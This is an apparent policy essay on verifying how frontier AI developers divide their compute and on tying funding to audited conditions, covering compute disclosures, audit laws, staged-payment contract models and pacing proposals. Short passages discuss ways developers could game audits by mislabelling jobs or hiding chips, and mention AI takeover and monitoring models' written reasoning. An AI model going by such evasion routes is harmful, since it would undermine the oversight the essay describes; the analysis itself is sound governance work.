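Harack and colleagues judge that rival states couldn't yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think a system that combines special monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have inspected could be possible sooner, within a few years. A method that needs new chips would take longer to cover all the chips in use, because developers often keep their chips for around five years.

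The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic, listing the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because a developer that wants to be believed can open its records today, while Harack and colleagues assume that the other side may be trying to cheat.

Using several layers of verification helps, provided they fail for different reasons. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. If three of them relied on the same forged list of chips, those three would count as one layer, and the chance of catching the violation would fall to about 94%. A private funder starts with only five layers because it has no intelligence agency.

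The field is growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a May meeting on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. But in a December overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, still found the technical tools unready for use in a treaty. A funder who wants an answer in 2027 will therefore have to rely mostly on records, inspections and people.

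### The checks of 2026

Several new checks appeared in 2026, but most of them look at a developer's safety practices and not at how it divides its compute.

In September Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. By early December OpenAI had announced that it would allow what thezvi, in *AI #197*, called "at least some form of embedded evaluators". Someone working inside a company can ask about things that no outside report would cover, and could compare the job records with what researchers say they are doing. The evaluators see only what the company gives them access to. It is unclear who pays them and whether the company can send them away.

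The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. An auditor of internal controls might find that a company has a sound process for approving large training runs, but still not learn what share of the company's chips those runs use.

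Illinois has gone further and passed an audit law, SB 315. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that the audits assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. Auditors therefore check commitments about compute only if the framework contains them. A draft federal bill would also have auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. Developers would have to hire the auditors themselves, from organisations licensed under a federal scheme.

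That arrangement has the same conflict of interest as financial auditing, since an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client. Licensing helps, because an auditor that overlooks faults can lose its licence. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditors itself and charging developers a fee to pay for them.

Only the AI Futures Project's proposal is aimed directly at how companies use compute. Lifland set out the case for Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures on 10 November, and Dean and Larsen published a detailed method a week later. It works like this:

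1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, its owner and the type of chip. Research jobs also need a record of the code and data, and jobs that run models need a record of which model they used.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs into serving customers, checking for misuse, capability research and other research. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how many stood idle.
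3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The company would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as non-capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If 10% of that compute were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to spot the mislabelling from the company's own description.

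Lifland says the auditor must confirm both that the compute it can see follows the published split and that there is no other compute. Baker and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between declared and undeclared uses. Ruling out other compute requires searching for hidden chips, so better job records alone can't complete the check.

Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. In their November post on the AI Futures Project's blog, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. The basic version may still help a company that wants to show good faith. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the figures in a document for which false statements carry legal liability, such as a financial filing, so that executives have a reason to check the numbers before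 signing. Lifland wants third-party auditors, ideally with government support, which could make them less dependent on the companies they check.

### What checking costs

Good evidence about compute use contains many of a developer's most valuable secrets, because job records show which experiments it runs, on what data and how well they work. Harack and colleagues treat this conflict between transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some agreements. An auditor with copies of several companies' records would also be an obvious target for spies.

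Some of the conflict has technical solutions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini without seeing the model's weights or showing Google the test questions. Both approved the code, and then the encrypted questions and weights went into a protected part of Google's hardware. The pilot checked results, but an auditor could process job records in much the same way. Secrecy also limited what the public learned, since AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score.

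Monitoring equipment also creates risks. A network tap, for example, gives attackers another device in the data centre to try to take over. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and that chip features which both monitor and enforce need special care. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government or company could use a monitoring system to switch off a rival's computers.

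Staff time is easier to estimate. If a company has 2,000 research jobs to classify every two weeks, and each takes a person ten minutes, the work takes about 330 hours, or four people working full-time. Software could handle most of the clear cases, leaving people to decide the mixed ones. This workload would be trivial for a developer that spends billions on compute but unreasonable for a university laboratory with 50 chips, which is one reason to limit such rules to the largest users.

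False confidence could do more damage than any of these. A company that passes an audit of its own weak safety framework may look safer than one that had no audit. If Kimpson's monitor were trained on a corrupted recording, it would miss forbidden training and everyone would be reassured. A funder who would have been cautious without verification may release money because of flawed verification.

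The best protection is to test the auditor by having a small team, with the company's agreement, secretly run mislabelled jobs to see whether the auditor finds them. Even an auditor who finds all 20 planted jobs could still be missing up to about 14% of jobs like them, and a determined company may hide its work in ways the testers never tried.

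## Funding released on verified conditions

A funder can release money or compute in instalments and require the developer to pass a check before each one. The check can cover how the developer used the resources, what results it got, or both. A small model of the contract shows how accurate these checks need to be.

### How large a tranche has to be

Suppose a developer can gain b by diverting resources from the agreed purpose. An auditor detects diversion with probability q and wrongly fails a compliant developer with probability f. A developer that fails loses a tranche worth L to it. On average, diverting is worth b − qL and complying is worth −fL, so compliance pays when

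(q − f) × L ≥ b

If b is $20 million, q is 0.5 and f is 0.1, L must be at least $50 million. It has to grow quickly as the checks get weaker:

| Chance of catching diversion (q) | Chance of failing a compliant developer (f) | Smallest L that works | Compliant developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $25m | $2.5m |
| 50% | 10% | $50m | $5m |
| 50% | 30% | $100m | $30m |
| 20% | 10% | $200m | $20m |
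| 12% | 10% | $1,000m | $100m |
| 10% | 10% | No amount | – |

When q is 20%, a compliant developer expects to lose $20 million to false failures, as much as it could have gained by cheating. It would refuse the contract unless the rest of the deal was worth more than $20 million. A bigger penalty can therefore make up for a weak check only until compliant developers start to refuse the contract.

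One remedy is to withhold the tranche only if the developer fails two independent audits. This lowers q from 50% to 25% and f from 10% to 1%. The smallest workable L rises from $50 million to about $83 million, but the compliant developer's expected loss falls from $5 million to about $0.8 million. The remedy doesn't work if the second auditor relies on the same faulty records as the first.

L is what losing the tranche costs the developer, which may be far less than the tranche's face value. If a foundation pays $50 million for safety research that costs $50 million to do, and the developer wouldn't otherwise want the research, losing the payment costs the developer nothing. If the developer keeps a fifth of the payment as profit, the tranche must be $250 million for L to be $50 million.

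After the last tranche is paid, the developer has no further funding at stake, so the funder needs another way to enforce the conditions. It can hold back part of the money until the final check, or include a repayment clause in the agreement. Holding money back is safer, because a developer in trouble may already have spent what it owes.

### Why funders pay anyway

The model assumes that the funder withholds the money when the conditions are not met. Around 1980, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described why funders often fail to do this. State enterprises in socialist economies were supposed to pay their costs from revenue, but governments kept covering their losses with subsidies, tax relief and easy loans. Managers came to expect a rescue, so they had little reason to economise. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint.

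Dewatripont and Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that even a lender that cares only about its own profit can end up continuing to fund a project that loses money overall. Suppose a funder pays $100 million for the first half of a project, and it goes badly. Finishing it would cost another $60 million and produce something worth $80 million. The whole project loses $80 million, but the first $100 million is already spent, so the funder is $20 million better off if it continues. A developer that foresees this can start a bad project and expect the funder to pay for the rest.

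If everyone expects the funder to forgive three failures out of four, the $50 million tranche in the first example has to become $200 million.

Dewatripont and Maskin found that dividing credit among many small lenders makes rescues less attractive. That deters bad projects but also good ones that are slow to pay off, which is a serious drawback for research.

The leading AI developers are obvious candidates for rescue. A government that uses a company's models for defence, or hopes to stay ahead of China, harms itself by cutting the company off. Broadcom and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with chips, would also lose money by withholding them, because Broadcom backs Anthropic's equipment debt and Amazon owns part of the company. The Trump administration showed that a government will sometimes punish a leading developer when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But that dispute was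 about limits on military use, and a government might be less determined to punish a missed safety condition.

Funders can make their threats to withhold funding more believable by keeping early tranches small, so that less money is spent before conditions are first checked, and by naming a second recipient in advance. A second recipient is easier to find for compute than for construction money, because a university can use withheld chip-hours the next day, while a half-built data centre is of little use to anyone else.

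### What to make payment depend on

| Condition on | What a funder can check | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Invoices, payments, suppliers' records | Overpay a partner, or move its own money elsewhere |
| Construction | Site visits, satellite images, power connections | Finish buildings that have no customers |
| Utilisation | Job records and power readings | Run pointless jobs or leave code slow |
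| Results | Tests that the developer hasn't seen | Negotiate easy targets or train towards the test |
| Safety evidence | Outside tests, interviews, planted faults | Choose favourable tests and disclose little |

The first three conditions mostly require the funder to verify use, and the last two require it to check results. The construction condition is the hardest to fake, but China's empty data centres met conditions like it. A better version releases funding only when the chips are running on full power and have finished a job for an outside customer.

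Spending conditions have a different fault: a developer that finds a way to do the work for half the price fails the condition because it has not spent the rest of the money.

Safety conditions can discourage developers from looking for problems. If a tranche of funding depends on finding no serious fault, the developer gains by looking less hard. A funder can avoid this by paying for the testing, including tests that find serious faults, and deciding separately whether to fund the next stage.

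Companies can also easily shape written safety evidence to suit themselves. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California law and another for its own policy. He also reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

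A sensible contract would probably pay most of the money for working capacity and hold back the rest until an outsider had verified a year of use.

### Three deals that pay in stages

The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to support chip factories. The department pays companies as they reach agreed construction and production milestones. A company that substantially expands advanced chipmaking in China within ten years may have to repay its whole award. Large recipients also agree to share unexpectedly high profits with the government.

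TSMC's funding went roughly to plan. The Taiwanese chipmaker won up to $6.6 billion and received the first $1.5 billion in late 2024, as its first Arizona factory went into production. Payment followed construction, though TSMC might have built the factory anyway.

With Intel, by contrast, the government dropped the project milestones instead of withholding the remaining money until the company caught up. Intel won up to $7.86 billion in November 2024 and had received $2.2 billion by early 2025, when it postponed its Ohio factory to 2030 or 2031, about five years later than first planned. In August 2025 the government used the unpaid $5.7 billion, along with $3.2 billion from a related defence programme, to buy about 10% of the company. The new terms also dropped the profit-sharing and gave Intel the cash sooner, but kept limits on share buybacks and on expansion in certain countries.

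This is close to what Kornai described. The US government saw no other American-owned company that could make the most advanced chips, so it couldn't easily let Intel fail. Intel's shares rose well above the $20.47 the government paid, but the government gave up most of its leverage over when the factories would open.

Britain will pay for results under its £150 million commitment to buy novel AI chips. When ministers announced the idea, then worth up to £100 million, in November 2025, they promised to buy chips for running AI models from British start-ups once the chips met set performance standards. The government pays nothing if no start-up succeeds, and it has to check the chips' performance but not how the start-ups spent their money.

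It is hard to write the standard before the chip exists. A chip can pass a speed test and still be useless to customers whose software won't run on it. The start-ups also need other funding until they have something to sell. The £150 million (about $200 million) is small for this industry, enough to fill roughly 6 megawatts of a data centre at the prices quoted earlier.

The scheme is too new to judge, but vaccines offer a precedent. In 2009 donors promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, with manufacturers paid extra for early doses if they agreed to supply later ones cheaply. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, credit the resulting vaccination programme with saving about 700,000 lives, though nobody knows how much of this would have happened without the commitment. The vaccines were already late in development, so the case is better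 evidence that a purchase promise gets factories built than that it leads to new inventions.

In the third deal, which was private, Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, releasing the money as each gigawatt of Nvidia systems came into operation, up to ten gigawatts. Nvidia could check this condition easily because it supplied the chips. But the condition rewarded OpenAI for buying Nvidia's chips, whether or not it used them well.

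The companies never turned the letter into a binding contract. Instead, Nvidia agreed in February 2026 to put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round, so nobody found out whether Nvidia would have refused to pay if a gigawatt of capacity had been late. The staged loans for Anthropic's TPUs are a firmer arrangement of this kind.

### Reallocating compute at a threshold or a date

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace", or control the speed of, automated AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version if better ones aren't ready. Several authors have since proposed specific conditions.

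| Proposal | What triggers it | What the developer does | What outsiders must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Automated research passes a risk threshold | Moves chips and staff to other work | How automated the research is, and where the resources went |
| AI Futures Project | A start date | Keeps capability research under a share of compute | How it divides all its compute |
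| Pachocki (OpenAI) | Prediction error reaches an agreed limit | Stops there until a monitoring milestone | The error, and whether the milestone is real |
| Amodei's proposed law | A much more capable model | Waits before using it to improve the next one | How it uses the model in-house |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants experts to specify in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what level. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources into either spreading existing capabilities or research that makes further automation safer. The company could spread capabilities by serving customers or building applications such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The safety research could improve the models or help society withstand misuse.

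A threshold lets people agree on a rule even if they disagree about the future. Someone who thinks automated research will never speed up progress much can accept a condition that they expect will never apply. The evidence is still mixed. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

IFP leaves others to set the threshold and the incentive. In terms of the contract model, L is missing. IFP's 23 recommendations are mostly preparation, such as prizes for verification technology, a data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything it does, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government body that tests AI models. For comparison, Anthropic spent more than $84 million on compute on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

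In a more specific plan from the AI Futures Project, Dean and Larsen propose that companies cap capability research starting in January 2027. In their example, a company cuts this research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, while non-capability research and the programs that screen for misuse each rise from 4% to 11%.

They estimate that a 15% cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use that time to agree on something more durable.

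A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute loosens as its total compute grows. If the total quadruples every year, 15% of next year's compute is 60% of this year's, so capability research would be back to nearly its old size within about a year. Better algorithms would also let researchers do more with each chip-hour. A lasting limit would require repeatedly lowering the percentage or capping the absolute amount of compute.

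Lifland argues that almost any such rule, even one that doesn't mention compute, depends on audited disclosure of compute use. If a law required companies to delay using a new model in-house, a company could break it by running the model on chips that nobody was monitoring.

### A limit on prediction error

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on the models instead. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he published on 22 November, reports log-perplexity (another name for the loss in the scaling laws) on OpenAI's internal codebase. The last column below converts each figure into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

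| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to solve open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not go past it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify the first limit or a starting date.

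One clear advantage of a limit on loss over a limit on compute is that it would still apply when a company uses a better algorithm to build a stronger model with the same chips, provided that the algorithm improves pre-training.

Pachocki concedes that the measure has weaknesses. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. Developers use different test data, and nobody knows how low loss can go. He expects small reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence near that minimum, so a small error in setting the limit could matter a lot.

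The first weakness looks the most damaging. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that on OpenAI's chart GPT-5.2 is little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's gains from reasoning models. A company that reached the limit could keep improving its models by putting its spare compute into reinforcement learning.

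The comparison between companies may be easier to fix. An outside body could keep a secret collection of recent text and code, run every developer's model on it, and measure the error per character rather than per token, because models divide text into tokens differently. It would have to replace the collection regularly, before developers learned to tune their models to it.

### Anthropic's delay

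On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve its security and its models' alignment first, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident prompted the delay.

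Smaller research projects have continued. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models, and over 100 more are moving.

Outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, nobody will see the new run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In its October filing, Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also suggests that the November announcement was less of a new sacrifice than it seemed.

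Anthropic could have made the delay easier to believe by giving an outside auditor the planned date and the required improvements beforehand. The auditor could then have checked the job records for a large training run.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and safety requirements that rise with a model's capability. Mynavi News adds that the authorities could block training or release if a model did not meet its safety requirements.

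The speed limit would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. If these waits ran one after another, at most four to six generations a year could contribute to their successors, however fast training became. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which would allow 26 generations a year, so for now it mainly gives researchers two weeks to examine a new model.

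Safety and security research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Projects that mix such research with other work would be as hard to classify here as they are in compute audits.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligent AI could surpass humans. Both companies now publicly agree that some limit is desirable, but they would measure it differently.

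### Who could make a developer accept

A developer can turn down conditional money. A $500 million grant would pay for less than five days of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate, and the company had plenty of cash even before its share sale. Conditions on grants will work better on start-ups and universities, but those are not the organisations people worry about most.

Governments have more leverage over things that money can't quickly buy, such as grid connections, building permits and public contracts. Making a permit depend on a compute audit would give the audit a large L. It would also let officials punish companies for unrelated reasons, and one of IFP's criteria for a good policy is that it avoids a regulatory apparatus that invites misuse.

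A law would bind companies that need nothing from the government. After the midterm elections, Democrats will have 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans. Wiblin sees better chances for narrower conditions that both parties like, such as requiring companies to secure their model weights against Chinese theft before they train more powerful models.

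Companies will object that China won't follow. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the American advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much AI compute. It adds that this advantage becomes more useful as AI takes over research, since more chips then mean more researchers. If that is right, a few months' delay matters less than keeping the lead in chips. The argument is much weaker if export controls fail.

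### Whether conditions favour the leaders

In June, when Anthropic raised the idea of a global slowdown, Futurism objected that stopping then would cement Anthropic's dominance. Whether a condition on funding would have the same effect depends on the form it takes.

Fixed costs, such as the cost of an audit, favour large companies unless small developers are exempt. A cap on the percentage of chips used for capability research is closer to neutral. If a leader with ten million chips and a challenger with one million both stay within a 15% cap, the leader can still use ten times as many chips for that research.

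A shared limit on capability helps followers, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while the others catch up. Pachocki's proposal could therefore reduce OpenAI's lead, at least in pre-training. The leader could still benefit if it helped write the milestone and already knew how to meet it.

Exempting developers that are behind would keep the market open, but a follower with a lot of compute could overtake the leader while the leader waits. An exemption therefore has to end before the follower reaches the limit.

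### Agreements between rivals

US antitrust law makes Pachocki's plan harder to carry out than Anthropic's. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products may be one, even if their intentions are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban that an engineers' society had placed on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that competition itself endangered public safety.

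Anthropic decided on its delay alone, so the delay carries much less risk. Companies can also jointly ask Congress to require a limit by law, and obeying that law is different from agreeing on a limit privately. Shared safety tests are usually easier to defend than shared limits because each company remains free to decide what to build.

The Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements under official supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they follow the approved plan. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is not a law, so it probably gives them no such defence.

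Investors could also become part of an unlawful agreement if they pass promises between several rival developers, so that each slows down because the others will. An investor that sets conditions for one developer is making an ordinary contract.

### Conditions that stop the wrong work

A badly chosen condition can block useful research while dangerous research continues elsewhere. Dean and Larsen count work that mixes safety and capability as capability research, so under a 15% cap this work would compete for chips with the company's next product, and the company might well drop it. The auditor could allow a small extra share for mixed projects that outside reviewers approve, but companies would then describe more of their work as mixed.

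Some losses would fall on people outside the contract. IFP warns that slower progress could delay cures, which is one reason it wants resources to go into applications rather than sit idle. Most existing medical uses could continue under its plan, but research that needed a stronger model would have to wait.

Conditions should also have an end date, so that someone has to justify renewing them. An end date matters most when nobody knows how to reach the milestone. If researchers never find a successor to monitoring written reasoning, Pachocki's limit would become the indefinite pause that Amodei rejects. Developers with idle training clusters and payments due would press for an easier milestone, and companies that wanted to continue would be among those judging it.
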